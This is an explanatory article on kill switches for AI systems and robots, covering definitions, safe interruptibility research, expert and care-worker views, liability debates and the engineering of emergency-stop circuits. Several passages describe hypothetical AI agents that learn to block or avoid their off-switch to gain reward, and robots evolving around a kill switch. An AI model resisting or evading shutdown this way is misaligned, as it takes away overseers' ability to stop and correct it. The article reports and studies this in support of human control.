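# Kill switches for AI robots: how they work, what experts say, and whether the law should require them

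## What is a kill switch for an AI system or a robot?

A kill switch is anything people can use to stop an AI system or a robot without its cooperation. The term comes from machinery, where it means the control that cuts a boat's engine or a saw's motor in an emergency. Engineers, journalists and lawmakers now also use it for robots and for the large AI models that run in data centres and increasingly control robots remotely.

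Suppose a robot carrying boxes through a warehouse turns towards a kneeling worker. The worker, or anyone nearby, can press a red button on the robot's body. An operator in a control room can send the robot a command to stop. If the AI model that plans the robot's movements runs on a supplier's computers in another city, the supplier can cut off the robot's access to the model.

Each of these is a kill switch only if it works whatever the robot's software is doing. If the control-room command has to go through the planning software, and that software is what has gone wrong, the robot may not stop. *Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) lists several ways an autonomous machine can become dangerous: it may have been given a wrong or incomplete objective, it may have learned a poor way of pursuing a good one, its sensors may misread the surroundings, its motors may fail to carry out the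 chosen action, or it may still be learning by trying things out. A robot whose cameras have missed the kneeling worker will not stop for him on its own, so the switch needs a way to stop the motors that bypasses the software controlling them.

The button on the robot's body is an emergency stop, a standardised control that halts hazardous motion when a person operates it. The machine-safety consultant Doug Nix (2011), in *Myth busting*, quotes the definition in the 2006 edition of ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops. By that definition, an emergency stop is meant to avert or reduce hazards to people, the machine or the work in progress, and "a single human action" triggers it.

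Remote disabling means stopping the robot over a network, whether its maker, its operator or a public authority does it. The control-room command and the supplier's cut-off both count, but they work differently. When the supplier cuts off the model, the robot stops receiving new instructions from it, and the on-board controller determines whether the robot brakes, finishes its last movement or keeps rolling. The worker needs the robot to reach a safe state, a condition in which the stopped system endangers nobody, such as an arm held still or a car parked off the road.

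Theorists use their own term, "off-switch", for a control that turns an agent off, usually reversibly. An agent is any system that selects actions in pursuit of a goal. Theorists study how an agent would behave towards such a control rather than how the control is built.

### Four degrees of stopping

Stopping a robot can mean halting a motion, pausing a task, shutting the system down or disabling it permanently. People use "kill switch" for all of these, but a device that does one well may be useless for another.

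The kneeling worker needs the robot to stop moving. Machine Design's *designing e stop switches* describes a safety guideline for chipmaking equipment. The guideline distinguishes the emergency stop from the emergency-off switch and requires the emergency stop to end all hazardous mechanical motion while leaving associated equipment on. On the warehouse robot, the wheels and arm would stop while the cameras and computer kept running, and the planning software might keep sending commands that no longer reached the motors.

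Pausing a task is gentler than an emergency stop. In the industrial version, which Nix calls a cycle stop, the machine completes its current cycle, then comes to rest and stays fully operable, sometimes still in automatic mode. The robot would still carry its box to the shelf, set it down and wait, so a pause would not protect anyone in its path. Nix says that treating the two controls as equivalent is a myth that can lead to injury or death. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), on machinery, also covers different kinds of stop under separate headings.

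Pressing an emergency stop button is not enough to shut a system down completely. The machine stays inoperable until someone resets it, but it may still hold energy, and a reset makes it live again. Nix recalls that in the 1990s factories often fitted locks to their emergency stop buttons so that nobody could reset a machine while a colleague was working on it. By 2011 no current standard accepted this practice. A repairer needs a circuit breaker, a disconnect switch or some other device that physically blocks the energy. AI systems are harder to shut down because the software may run somewhere other than the robot. Cutting all power to one robot can leave the model that directed it running and directing another.

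Disabling a system permanently means destroying its hardware, deleting its software or withdrawing something it needs to start again. Most devices called kill switches do something milder than the name suggests. A smartphone's kill switch, for example, makes a stolen phone useless to the thief but lets the owner restore it. A worse emergency does not always require a more drastic stop. Stopping a robot's motion within a second or so is enough to protect a worker on the factory floor, whereas deleting the model would not help in time.

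### What a switch has to specify

Saying that a robot "has a kill switch" leaves out important details: what the switch stops, who can operate it, what triggers it, how fast it acts, what state it leaves the system in and whether the system can interfere with it. For the warehouse robot, the answers might be as follows.

| | Button on the robot | Control-room command | Cutting off the remote model |
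|---|---|---|---|
| What it stops | The motors of one robot | One robot or the whole fleet | New instructions to one robot, or to every robot that uses the model |
| Who can operate it | Anyone within reach | Staff with access to the system | The model's supplier |
| What triggers it | A push | An operator's command or an automatic alarm | The supplier's decision |
| How fast it acts | At once, apart from braking distance | As soon as an operator notices and the network delivers | As fast as another company responds |
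| What state it leaves | Motionless until someone resets it | Whatever the command specifies | Whatever the on-board controller does without instructions |
| How the system could interfere | By standing so that nobody can reach the button | By failing to process the command | By switching to a model stored on board |

Factory practice and AI research differ on who should be able to operate a kill switch. Machine builders make the stop button large and conspicuous so that even a panicking bystander can use it. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a 2016 paper by Orseau and Armstrong on machines that learn by trial and error, proposes that people should be able to interrupt a robot only in ways its designers have specified, such as a remote control or a digitally signed message. Both positions are reasonable for the machines they concern. A bystander who wrongly stops a saw stops work for a few minutes,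 whereas a stranger who could halt a whole fleet of robots could do a good deal of harm. But every check on who is pressing the button also delays someone with good reason to press it.

Definitions also differ on whether a person must trigger the stop. ISO 13850 requires a human action, and Nix infers from this that an emergency stop can never be automatic. The US workplace-safety regulator's rule for cranes, quoted in Machine Design, includes a "manually or automatically operated" switch. Orseau and Armstrong also allow for both, and give the example of an interruption that begins when a system detects that the robot is at the edge of a cliff. With a dead man's switch, common on trains and lawn mowers, the operator must hold a lever to keep the machine running, and letting go stops it.

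How quickly a kill switch stops a machine is closely tied to the state it leaves the machine in. An emergency stop halts a machine as quickly as possible, wherever it is in its cycle, and Nix warns that the forces involved can damage it. Orseau and Armstrong's robot might stop moving as soon as it is interrupted, or it might step back from a cliff first. Riedl and Harrison also allow for either a switch that freezes the machine or one that hands control to a human driver. Freezing is the wrong choice if a robot arm has already pinned someone against a rack, and the standard stop categories for machinery therefore differ in when the power goes off.

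A robot can interfere with its kill switch without being hostile or knowing that the switch exists. Riedl and Harrison describe a learning robot that happens to block the way to its stop button. It then runs for longer and collects more reward, so it learns to repeat the action. Whether real learning machines would do this is a separate research question.

### Human oversight and the "ultimate" option

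Human oversight means the arrangements that let people monitor, overrule and stop an AI system. Stopping a system depends on monitoring it, because people won't press a stop button unless they have noticed a danger.

In the warehouse, the robot would have several layers of oversight. Its instructions keep it out of the aisles where people walk. Its speed is capped, and a scanner brakes the wheels when anything comes too close. An operator supervises on a screen. The kill switch is for cases these measures fail to handle, which is why people call it the ultimate option. Riedl and Harrison write that it gives human operators "the final authority" to interrupt the machine and steer it to safety.

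"Ultimate" therefore means last in order, not strongest. Nix makes the same distinction for ordinary machines. Guards and sensors act automatically before a person meets the hazard, while an emergency stop helps only "once something has already gone wrong". Canadian standards class the emergency stop as a complementary protective measure, so a manufacturer cannot install one in place of guards. The button may well protect the kneeling worker less than the scanner does, because somebody has to notice him and reach the button in time.

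A kill switch is valuable because it is independent of the robot's other safeguards. If the speed cap, the scanner and the control-room command all run on one computer, a single fault can disable all of them, along with any stop button wired through that computer.

### From the line shaft to the "big red button"

The emergency stop is older than the electric motor. Nix recounts that in early factories, a waterwheel or steam engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts and clutches carried the power to each machine. If a worker's sleeve caught in the gears, stopping the central engine took too long and shut down the whole factory, so builders needed a way to stop one machine quickly. A warehouse where one remote model directs every robot has a somewhat similar layout, and presents the same awkward choice between stopping one machine and stopping them all.

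Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk (2012), in *Embodied artificial evolution*, proposed a kill switch for robots that reproduce. Computer scientists had long used artificial evolution to improve designs inside a computer, by varying them, testing them and letting the better ones reproduce. Eiben and his colleagues proposed doing this in the physical world, with robots or artificial organisms that produce real offspring. They worried about runaway evolution, in which the population grows uncontrollably and perhaps develops new and unwanted features. Researchers could confine such experiments to secure laboratories, as they do with dangerous germs, but that would rule out robot companions, waste-eating organisms and medical nano-robots inside the body. Eiben and his colleagues considered a kill switch necessary for such uses, so that human supervisors could shut the system down whenever they saw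 fit.

They found models for the kill switch in synthetic biology, where researchers had already worked on "suicide genes" that make an engineered cell die. They recognized that robots might evolve a way around the switch, since evolution is good at finding solutions that designers never thought of. They also described a "freeze switch", which would end further evolution once the robots had the desired properties but leave them alive. Both switches were precautions, because no robot could then copy its own motors and electronics, a problem the paper calls unsolved.

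Nine years later, Eiben and colleagues from ecology and philosophy moved the kill switch to the place where robots are made. *Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, 2021) proposes that robots reproduce only in a central facility with 3D printers and assembly arms, where people could count the new robots, cap their number and test each one before release. The switch would stop reproduction there but leave existing robots running. It is part of a wider scheme of what the paper calls meaningful human control, in which people who don't steer a process directly still monitor it, set its limits and take responsibility for it. They would use the switch if they saw that the robots no longer served human interests. The paper acknowledges that this could fail. Robots might find another way to reproduce, which it considers very unlikely, or people might grow too fond of them to shut the process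 down.

The wider public learned of the idea in June 2016 through Orseau and Armstrong's paper. Orseau worked at Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, and Armstrong at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, where Armstrong was also an associate, announced the paper on 1 June. Its *new paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) reprinted the abstract, according to which a human operator may now and then have to "press the big red button" to stop a harmful sequence of actions.

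TechCentral.ie reported in *Google DeepMind's kill switch research may ease AI fears* (8 June 2016) that DeepMind was working on a kill switch for robots and other AI systems, as a second line of defence in case a smart machine overrode its own off button. Myers wrote for the World Economic Forum, in *Now scientists are building a 'kill switch' for Artificial Intelligence*, that DeepMind and Oxford had teamed up to develop a "red button". Business Insider described the aim more accurately, as making sure that AI agents do not learn to prevent humans from taking control.

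The paper assumes the button exists and examines mathematically whether a learning machine would pick up habits from being interrupted. The Future of Humanity Institute illustrated the point with a Mars rover in training on Earth. Whenever the rover strays out of bounds, its trainers switch it off and carry it back. It must not learn to rely on their help, because there may be nobody on Mars to give it. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) called the newspapers' description misleading, because "installing a kill switch is no technical challenge" and the difficulty lies in training a machine that does not learn to avoid it. That is fair for a button that cuts the power to one robot, but less so for a machine that becomes dangerous when it freezes, or for a model that runs as many copies in several data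 centres.

Politicians have since begun using the phrase about such models. On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered state agencies to advance plans for a "kill switch" that could shut down advanced AI models in an emergency, according to China Daily's *California governor calls for 'kill switch' for AI models* (2026). The order also calls for an expert panel to develop new safety measures, according to Chen's *California governor wants to implement a kill switch for frontier AI models* (2026). Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A month later, Klaassen and Frazier wrote in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that lawmakers wanted such switches but had left unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified.

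## What have experts said about making a shutdown option compulsory?

Robot experts broadly agree that people should have the final say over a robot's most serious decisions. But interviewers have tended to ask them about autonomy or trust, not the narrower question of whether the law should require a kill switch. It is hard to infer their views on that question from their other answers. A surgeon may insist on approving each step of an operation without having any view on how to cut the robot's power. An engineer may think every factory robot needs a stop button but see no reason to require one on a toy.

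A lawyer and a professor debated shutdown in London in 2017, and care professionals have asked for a shutdown option in a robot that would work among their patients. Their reasons differ, and few concern the runaway machine that politicians usually imagine.

### Does liability depend on an off button?

The London debate took place on 24 May 2017 at the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body for engineers. According to IET's *Do we need a kill switch?* (2017), Mark Deem, a lawyer at the firm Cooley, argued that questions of legal liability become impossible if people cannot switch the machine off. He wanted clear limits on the role and responsibilities of robots and of the humans who design, build and operate them. Joanna Bryson, a professor at the University of Bath, replied.

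Deem's argument links the ability to stop a machine with liability for the damage it does. In the warehouse example, suppose the robot runs into the kneeling worker. If the operator had a working stop command and ignored the alarm, a court could ask why. If the command existed but failed, the court could consider whether whoever built it was liable. If nobody could have stopped the robot, the operator will argue that it was beyond human control, and the manufacturer may argue that it learned the behaviour after leaving the factory. Since both would then have a defence, the worker may have nobody to sue.

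Deem seems to have overstated how much liability depends on a kill switch, because courts already hold people responsible for things they cannot stop. Someone who lights a bonfire on a windy day may have to pay if it burns a neighbour's shed, and a carmaker may have to pay for faulty brakes although nobody at the company could have stopped the car. A legislature could likewise make a robot's manufacturer or owner pay for the harm it causes, whether or not it has a kill switch, though liability may be harder to apportion without one.

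A compulsory switch would also change who gets blamed when a robot injures a worker. Once every robot has a button, the manufacturer's lawyer can ask why a colleague standing two metres from the injured worker did not press it. That may be fair if the colleague had ten seconds and some training, but much less so if the robot turned without warning. A law requiring the switch would therefore have to define the responsibilities of people within reach of it, or it might protect manufacturers better than workers.

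The Robot Report's *AI rules are necessary, say European regulators* mentions that the European Parliament's legal affairs committee had proposed compulsory kill switches for robots, but leaves open whether robots need them. The article also suggests that investigators should have access to a robot's "black box", including its sensor data and the choices its software made, because this would make it much easier to determine fault. Such a recording may help an injured worker's lawyer establish fault in court more than a kill switch would, although a switch might have prevented the injury.

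In June 2016, a year before the debate, Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, commented to the BBC on Orseau and Armstrong's work. Sharkey said it was paramount to be able to switch a system off in an instant, because a machine that learns from rewards can always find a shortcut that cuts out its operator. Sharkey thought it would be even better if a program could detect that it was going wrong and stop itself. Such a program would be a useful safeguard but not a kill switch, since it would depend on the software detecting its own errors.

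Sharkey's reason and Deem's support different laws. If the danger is that a learning machine will evade its operator's control, the law should focus on machines that learn and on whether the switch still works after they have learned. If the problem is that nobody can assign blame, a simple machine that doesn't learn could cause it too, and the law's main concern should be that an identifiable person had the power to stop the machine.

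### What robot experts want people to control

Izaguirre Orozco (2019), in *Robots and Humans*, interviewed six specialists in AI and robotics from Estonia and the United States: a researcher, two professors, two postdoctoral researchers and a master's student. Izaguirre Orozco asked them to imagine robots that could communicate at a human level and sometimes behaved unexpectedly, then asked 24 questions about trust, bias, friendship with robots and fear of them. Two of the questions were about how autonomous and how predictable robots should be. None was about whether people should be able to switch a robot off, or whether the law should guarantee that they can.

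The experts would trust a robot to work alone on narrow, repetitive tasks, but they wanted a human to supervise and make the critical decisions. Most also wanted robots to be predictable, though they admitted that a fully predictable robot would defeat the purpose of building an autonomous one. This makes safeguards hard to design, because people buy autonomous robots to handle situations nobody planned for, which is when a supervisor is least able to tell a clever solution from a malfunction.

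One of the six did bring up shutdown, as a reason not to worry. This expert said that engineers don't fear a robot uprising because when you work with a robot in a laboratory "you can pull the plug anytime". Experts can thus depend on a kill switch without asking for one. In a laboratory, the engineer knows where the robot's cable is, and ending the experiment early is not a problem. A delivery robot on a pavement runs on a battery, and the pedestrian in front of it may not know how to stop it. The expert's confidence is reasonable in the laboratory, but it would apply on the pavement only if somebody had made sure that the robot had an equivalent of the plug.

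The first expert Izaguirre Orozco lists wanted much stronger controls than the others. This expert thought a world body of ethics and robotics specialists, free of political pressure, should provide human supervision for every robot. The expert worried most about robots that cooperate. A swarm of drones surveying the Amazon rainforest needs some freedom to find its way between the trees, but the same swarm would be alarming if somebody armed it. The expert thought anyone who sold such surveillance technology for military use should face a fine or prison, but that people should first have time to learn the rules.

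This expert also came closest to proposing a compulsory form of shutdown. The expert based the idea on the US Food and Drug Administration, described as a response to medical trials that had treated poor people like laboratory animals. The expert said there should be a checklist of what it means to be human, and any robot that violated it should be "taken out", whatever its makers had built it for. A regulator would use this power over weeks or months to withdraw a harmful model of robot from the market, so it would not protect a person whom one of those robots was about to hit.

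In the same interview, the expert discussed a household robot that is asked to wake its owner at six, when the owner turns out not to want to get up. The expert said a robot with no snooze button would bother the owner, because people dislike any machine that dominates them. A snooze button also matters for safety, though few people would call it a safety device. Owners who have no easy way to quiet a robot will probably use the most drastic control available. If they press a shutdown switch every morning, anyone monitoring it will have trouble telling when a press signals a real problem.

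Some experts favored leaving more decisions to the machine. One held that, where a decision rests on strong statistics, people should always trust the computer, even when it seems to be making the wrong choice. Another expected robots to improve as they were given more autonomy, since they react faster than people, but added that some developers were giving them more autonomy than their accuracy could support. If these experts are right, some people who use an override will interrupt a machine that was correct, a drawback that supporters of overrides seldom consider.

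Izaguirre Orozco's second expert said that humans should make high-level decisions, such as those of a government, and robots should make low-level ones, such as how to pick up a package or drill a hole. The expert then described a robot told to empty a bin into which somebody has accidentally dropped a wedding ring. The robot empties the bin with perfect mechanical reliability, but its owner would very much have wanted to stop it. A switch would have helped only if the owner had noticed the ring in time.

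Milford, Elger and Shaw, in *That's just weird*, spoke to a larger and more specialised group about the ethics of a car that decides to kill somebody. The group consisted of 46 experts responsible for developing, deploying or regulating autonomous vehicles. The interviewers presented two situations resembling the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one. They asked for a first opinion, then changed the details to see what would make the expert reconsider. The experts leaned towards whatever did the least harm overall, but with many qualifications.

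Those opinions concern what the car itself should do, and they leave open whether a person should be able to take over from it or shut it down. Taking over also differs from shutting down. A driver who takes over needs the car to keep working, with steering and brakes that respond at once, whereas shutting it down may leave it stationary in a traffic lane. Neither option would help much in the situations that Milford and colleagues described, because a person has perhaps a second to act before a collision, and a passenger who has been reading will not react well in that time. The experts' answers therefore mostly concern what engineers should program beforehand.

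*An Evaluation Schema for the Ethical Use of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Christen, Burri and colleagues, 2017) lists criteria for buyers of security robots to apply to a rescue robot, a surveillance drone or a weapon. Some criteria concern the operator, including how far the operator can control the robot and how much training that takes. The list is based on 21 interviews with experts in technology, law, military affairs and ethics, and on a two-day workshop in Zurich with officials from the Swiss government and the International Committee of the Red Cross. The technology centre of the Swiss defence department paid for the work because it wanted help deciding which robots to buy.

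The buyer marks each criterion green, amber or red, or grey if it does not apply. Christen and colleagues say that the more amber and red marks a robot gets, the more justification its buyer needs, but no number of red marks rules a robot out. This is milder than a legal requirement, and it has advantages in security work, where robots vary widely. A buyer could accept a weak stop mechanism on a slow robot that searches rubble but refuse the same mechanism on an armed one. The disadvantage is that a buyer in a hurry can write a justification for almost anything, and bystanders have no say in it.

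Christen and colleagues consulted experts in 21 interviews but did not ask them to endorse the report, so being interviewed does not mean that an expert supported these criteria.

*Alignment and safety challenges in a superintelligent AI landscape* examines views on AI systems more capable than any human. Jõemaa recruited five members of online communities devoted to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and compared their answers with five YouTube interviews with well-known figures in the field. The forum members doubted that current safety measures could keep up with the technology and wanted companies and governments to work together on international measures. They also discussed stopping or slowing the development of AI. Unlike a kill switch, a halt to development would prevent companies from building new models but leave existing ones running.

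### The people who would work beside the robot

The most direct demand for a shutdown mechanism comes from long-term care. *User requirements for an emotion-intelligent autonomous care robot in long-term care* reports what healthcare professionals would need from a robot that moves about by itself and responds to people's emotions. They wanted it to survive collisions and rough handling, and stressed that it must have an emergency shut-down mechanism. They were concerned mainly about how residents might behave, rather than about faulty software. Anything new on the ward can provoke unexpected behaviour in residents, some of whom have dementia, and a resident may attack the robot.

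In their scenario, the robot may be doing exactly what its designers intended, but it keeps approaching or talking to a frightened resident, and a nurse needs it to stop so that the resident can calm down. An automatic safeguard could easily miss the problem because the robot's sensors might register no obstacle or malfunction, while the nurse, who knows the resident, would see the trouble coming. This may be the most practical argument for a switch that a person operates, because people in the room have information that the machine lacks.

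The care professionals also wanted a simple interface and a short start-up time. Both affect whether staff use a shutdown mechanism. If the robot takes ten minutes to restart during a busy shift, they will hesitate to stop it.

Residents may want an off switch for privacy. *The Effects of Stakeholder Perceptions on the Use of Humanoid Robots* describes a survey of older people and caregivers who had interacted with a humanoid robot. The older participants rated having control over the robot and being able to switch it off for privacy more highly than the caregivers did. A robot that helps somebody dress or reminds them to take their pills also brings cameras and microphones into the bedroom, so they may want it off even when it is working properly.

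In earlier research that the same article discusses, caregivers disagreed about whether an older person should be in charge of the robot, mainly because of worries about security. But if the older person is not in charge, somebody else may program the robot against that person's wishes, which according to the article would undermine the user's autonomy. Noel Sharkey and Amanda Sharkey had also asked who is responsible if a robot obeys an older person's command and somebody gets hurt. A compulsory off-switch would not settle the disagreement over control. A resident who can switch the robot off may disable the machine that would have called for help after a fall. If only the staff can switch it off, the resident loses the privacy that made the switch valuable. A law that only required "a means of switching off" would leave each care home to decide who can use it.

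In surgery, people ask for a safeguard that applies before a shutdown would be needed. *Multidisciplinary Expert Perspectives on a Conceptual Autonomous Mini Surgical Robot* reports interviews with gynaecologists, nurses and engineers about a robot that exists only as a concept. One gynaecologist said that a robot should never make critical clinical decisions "without physician approval". A mechanical engineer proposed safety protocols and a system of controlled authorisation. Another gynaecologist expected it to be hard to determine who was responsible for a complication, a concern that Deem also raises.

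If a robot needs the surgeon's approval before it acts, a distracted surgeon causes a delay, but if it carries on until somebody uses a kill switch, a distracted surgeon may cause an injury. Approval is therefore safer for a decision that can wait, such as whether to remove a piece of tissue, but it is useless once the instrument has slipped. A hospital would presumably want both, and a surgeon's insistence on approval is little guide to how a kill switch should work.

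*Embedding ethics up front in AI and robotics* reports a survey of future engineers, who may one day have to build such controls. About 40% said that they had moral objections to some technology in robotics or AI, 31% had none, and the rest did not know or had no opinion. When those with objections were asked to explain them in their own words, the most prominent concern was highly autonomous AI in war, criminal justice and healthcare. Many objected to machines making consequential decisions without human oversight, which is more telling because the question did not suggest oversight as an answer. However, a student who objects to autonomous weapons may want no such weapons at all, even ones with a kill switch.

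### How far the evidence goes

The interviewers and survey researchers asked different people about different things, and only two groups dealt squarely with switching a robot off.

| Study | Who answered | Main subject | What they said about stopping or control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Izaguirre Orozco | Six AI and robotics experts | Attitudes to robots | Supervise critical decisions; one mentioned pulling the plug |
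| Milford and colleagues | 46 autonomous-vehicle experts | Fatal collisions | Gave opinions on the car's own decisions |
| Christen and colleagues | 21 experts on technology, law, the military and ethics | Buying security robots | Operator control is among the resulting criteria |
| Jõemaa | Five members of AI alignment forums | AI safety | Discussed stopping or slowing development |
| *User requirements for an emotion-intelligent autonomous care robot in long-term care* | Healthcare professionals | Needs in long-term care | Asked for an emergency shut-down |
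| *The Effects of Stakeholder Perceptions on the Use of Humanoid Robots* | Older people and caregivers | Humanoid robots in care | Older people put more weight on switching it off |
| *Multidisciplinary Expert Perspectives on a Conceptual Autonomous Mini Surgical Robot* | Gynaecologists, nurses and engineers | A proposed surgical robot | Wanted a physician to approve critical decisions |
| *Embedding ethics up front in AI and robotics* | Future engineers | Ethical awareness and objections | Disliked consequential decisions without oversight |

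Interview researchers usually choose people because they know the subject, a method called purposive sampling. This is a good way to collect reasons. For example, a designer might not guess that nurses want a shutdown mechanism because of how residents treat the robot. A single nurse can explain this, and the designer doesn't need to know what percentage of nurses agree.

Even a small group of experts can raise a fairly wide range of views, but a larger group is more likely to include dissenters. Suppose that one robot expert in ten objects to compulsory kill switches and would say so in an interview. A researcher who picked six experts at random would have about a 47% chance of meeting at least one objector (1 − 0.9⁶). With 21 experts the chance rises to 89%, and with 46 it exceeds 99%. So even when all six experts in a small study agree, a sizeable minority of other experts may disagree.

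Small groups give a much less reliable estimate of how common a view is. If three out of six randomly chosen experts called for a kill switch, the true share among all experts could plausibly lie between about 12% and 88%. With 23 out of 46, the range would narrow to roughly 35% to 65%. The uncertainty in the real studies is greater, because these ranges assume random selection. People who agree to an hour's interview about the dangers of AI probably feel more strongly about it than their colleagues. Izaguirre Orozco warns that six interviews are too few to generalise from.

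Silence is also hard to interpret. An expert who never mentions a kill switch may oppose it, may not have thought of it, or may take it for granted, as the engineer with the plug did. Researchers could separate these groups by asking whether a particular robot should have a switch, whether the law should require it, and who should be able to press it. Naming the robot would help because people asked "Should AI have a kill switch?" could picture anything from a lawn mower to a rogue superintelligence, and they may well say yes to a switch for one while thinking of the other.

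Each expert's knowledge covers only part of the question. A roboticist can say whether an arm will drop its load when the power goes off. Whether Parliament should oblige every manufacturer to fit a switch depends on costs, enforcement and how people use the switch, subjects on which a roboticist may be well informed but is not an expert. A lawyer such as Deem could explain what a court would do with a machine that nobody can stop, but not how often such machines will exist. Legal scholars have also objected to relying on kill switches. For example, *Towards an effective transnational regulation of AI* argues that the switch may be badly designed or that the machine may have reason to resist it.

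*Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, a review of research on the dangers AI poses to workers, found that fewer than half of the studies it covered identified any way of controlling those dangers. Almost none of the proposed controls had been tested in practice. The review lists the off-switch as an unsolved engineering problem because it is hard to build a reliable one and hard to train an AI system to stop a harmful sequence of actions. Workers who train these systems and those who only work near them both bear the risk.

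## How does an emergency stop on a robot work, and when is stopping dangerous?

Engineers know how to build a reliable emergency stop for an ordinary industrial robot. It interrupts something the robot needs in order to move, usually the power to its motors, and doesn't depend on the robot's software. Cutting the power suits a wheeled robot in a warehouse or an arm bolted to a factory floor, since both are safest when nothing is driving them. But a walking robot, a drone or a driverless car may hurt somebody because it has lost power, so its designers have to find another way to stop it.

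### From the button to the motor

The red button on the warehouse robot has two electrical contacts behind it. Both are normally closed, which means that current flows through them until someone presses the button and breaks both circuits. A broken wire to the button also cuts the current, so the robot halts at once and somebody comes to find out why. If the button were wired like a doorbell, where pressing it completes the circuit, a broken wire could go unnoticed until someone tried to stop the robot.

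The electrical contacts in a stop button can stick together with age, so the force of the hand pushes them apart through rigid parts, without relying on a spring. Engineers call this direct opening action. A latch then holds the button down. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for these buttons, *Low-voltage switchgear and controlgear* (2026), includes tests of the latch and tests with shocks, vibration and hammer blows. The button must also be red on a yellow background, according to the sensor maker Leuze.

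Each contact has its own circuit, or channel, running to a safety relay, a small dedicated device that monitors the circuits and stops the robot if either one opens. Pressing the button should open both, so if only one opens, that indicates a fault and the relay also blocks a restart. Larger installations often use a safety controller instead, a computer with duplicate processors that check each other's results.

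The relay cuts the motors' power through two heavy-duty switches in series, called contactors. High currents can weld one contactor shut, but the other will still break the circuit. Many newer motor drives instead use an electronic function called safe torque off, which blocks the signals that make the motor turn but leaves the drive live. The 2016 edition of IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, revised the requirements for this function (IEC, 2016).

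When a motor loses torque, it stops driving the arm, but a heavy arm keeps moving under its own momentum. Robot arms therefore have brakes that springs clamp shut and electricity holds open, so they engage when the power fails. Machines without such brakes may coast for a while, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to keep out of the area until the machine has stopped.

The last step is the reset, which must not itself restart the machine under ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the third edition of the emergency-stop standard ISO 13850. Restarting takes a separate command. The technical manual of OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, describes an accident that shows why a robot should not restart by itself. A service worker was cleaning the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor signalled the robot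 to resume its path, and the robot hit the worker.

### Why the AI has no part in it

None of these components contains the AI model that plans the robot's movements. The model may trigger a stop, for instance when the cameras detect a person, but it should not be able to prevent, delay or undo one. ABB's robots receive emergency stops through dedicated safety inputs or safety protocols, according to the manual's section on *Robot stopping functions*. OSHA also describes limiting devices, which stop an arm at the edge of its permitted space and work independently of the control program.

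Keeping the stop separate also lets engineers estimate how often it will fail. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report by a study group of the engineering association IEEE, says the standard for industrial robots requires the most important safety functions to reach "performance level d". At this level, the probability of a dangerous failure, meaning one that would leave the stop not working when somebody needed it, is between one in ten million and one in a million per hour. At the upper end of that range, a robot running day and night would have a dangerous failure about every 114 years, and a fleet of a thousand would have one roughly every six weeks. A large operator therefore needs to test its stop buttons regularly, even if their circuits meet the standard.

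Nobody can make the same calculation for a neural network. Relays wear out at roughly known rates, but a model's mistakes depend on its camera input, so odd lighting in one aisle may cause errors in every robot in the fleet on the same afternoon. An update can also change how the model responds to a stop command that it handled perfectly in last month's tests.

### What the standards demand of a stop

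ISO 13850 applies to nearly all machines except hand-held ones and those for which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. The stop function must always be available and override every other function in every operating mode. It must not interfere with other protective functions, such as one that frees a trapped person. It must also stop the machine without creating additional hazards or requiring further action from anyone.

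The most demanding rule, and perhaps the least known, is that the designer must work out the consequences of a stop in advance, so that a person deciding whether to press the button does not have to consider them. A colleague who sees the warehouse robot heading for the kneeling worker should be able to hit the button without wondering whether the boxes will fall on him.

An emergency stop button stops a section of the machinery fixed in advance, which the standard calls the span of control. Leuze says an emergency stop must include the entire machine unless this would cause hazards. In a warehouse with fifty robots, "the entire machine" could mean one robot or all of them, and stopping all fifty may leave one blocking a fire exit.

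IEC 60204-1 sorts stops into three categories by whether and when they cut the power. A category 0 stop cuts it immediately. Universal Robots' *Glossary* defines this as an uncontrolled stop in which each joint brakes as fast as possible, so the arm can leave its programmed path. A category 1 stop uses the motors to bring the robot to rest along that path, then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also brings the robot to rest under control but leaves the power on.

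A category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately, depends on very few working parts, so Universal Robots uses it when the safety system has a fault. But a long arm holding a heavy part may swing outside its planned path. A category 1 stop is smoother but relies on more of the machine. In one ABB controller, described in *Protective stop and emergency stop*, the motors brake the arm and the power goes off after about a second. If the motors failed to brake at all, an arm moving at one metre per second would travel about another metre before the power went off. A category 1 stop is dependable because the power is cut at the end, and Schneider Electric does not count the controlled slowing before that as safety-relevant.

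A category 2 stop leaves the power on, and according to wenglor's *Stop Category* it may not serve as an emergency stop. A robot arm that still has power could start moving again through a software error while somebody is reaching under it. When the categories conflict, Kollmorgen's *Stop and emergency stop function* gives category 0 priority.

### Wireless stops and hold-to-run controls

The operator in the warehouse control room has no wire to the robot, so she can't use a normally closed contact. A radio message saying "stop" is unreliable, because the robot may drive behind a steel rack and lose the signal just when she needs to stop it. Designers therefore reverse the logic, much as they do with the button, so that the robot stops when messages cease. Her transmitter sends a short message many times a second as long as all is well. Engineers call this signal a heartbeat. Each message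 usually carries a counter and a check code so that the robot can detect corrupted or repeated messages.

Designers must judge how long the robot should wait for a missing heartbeat. A robot that travels at 1.5 metres per second and waits half a second will cover 75 centimetres before it begins to brake. If it waits a tenth of a second, it will cover 15 centimetres, but any brief burst of interference may stop it. IEC (2016) refers designers of cableless controls to a separate standard, IEC 62745.

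Another risk with portable controls is that someone may grab a unit that has a flat battery or belongs to a different robot, and press a stop button that has no effect on the robot they want to stop. The 2026 edition of IEC's standard for stop buttons has a new annex on illuminated buttons, which can change colour to show whether they are active. This seems a modest improvement, since a person in a panic may not look at the light.

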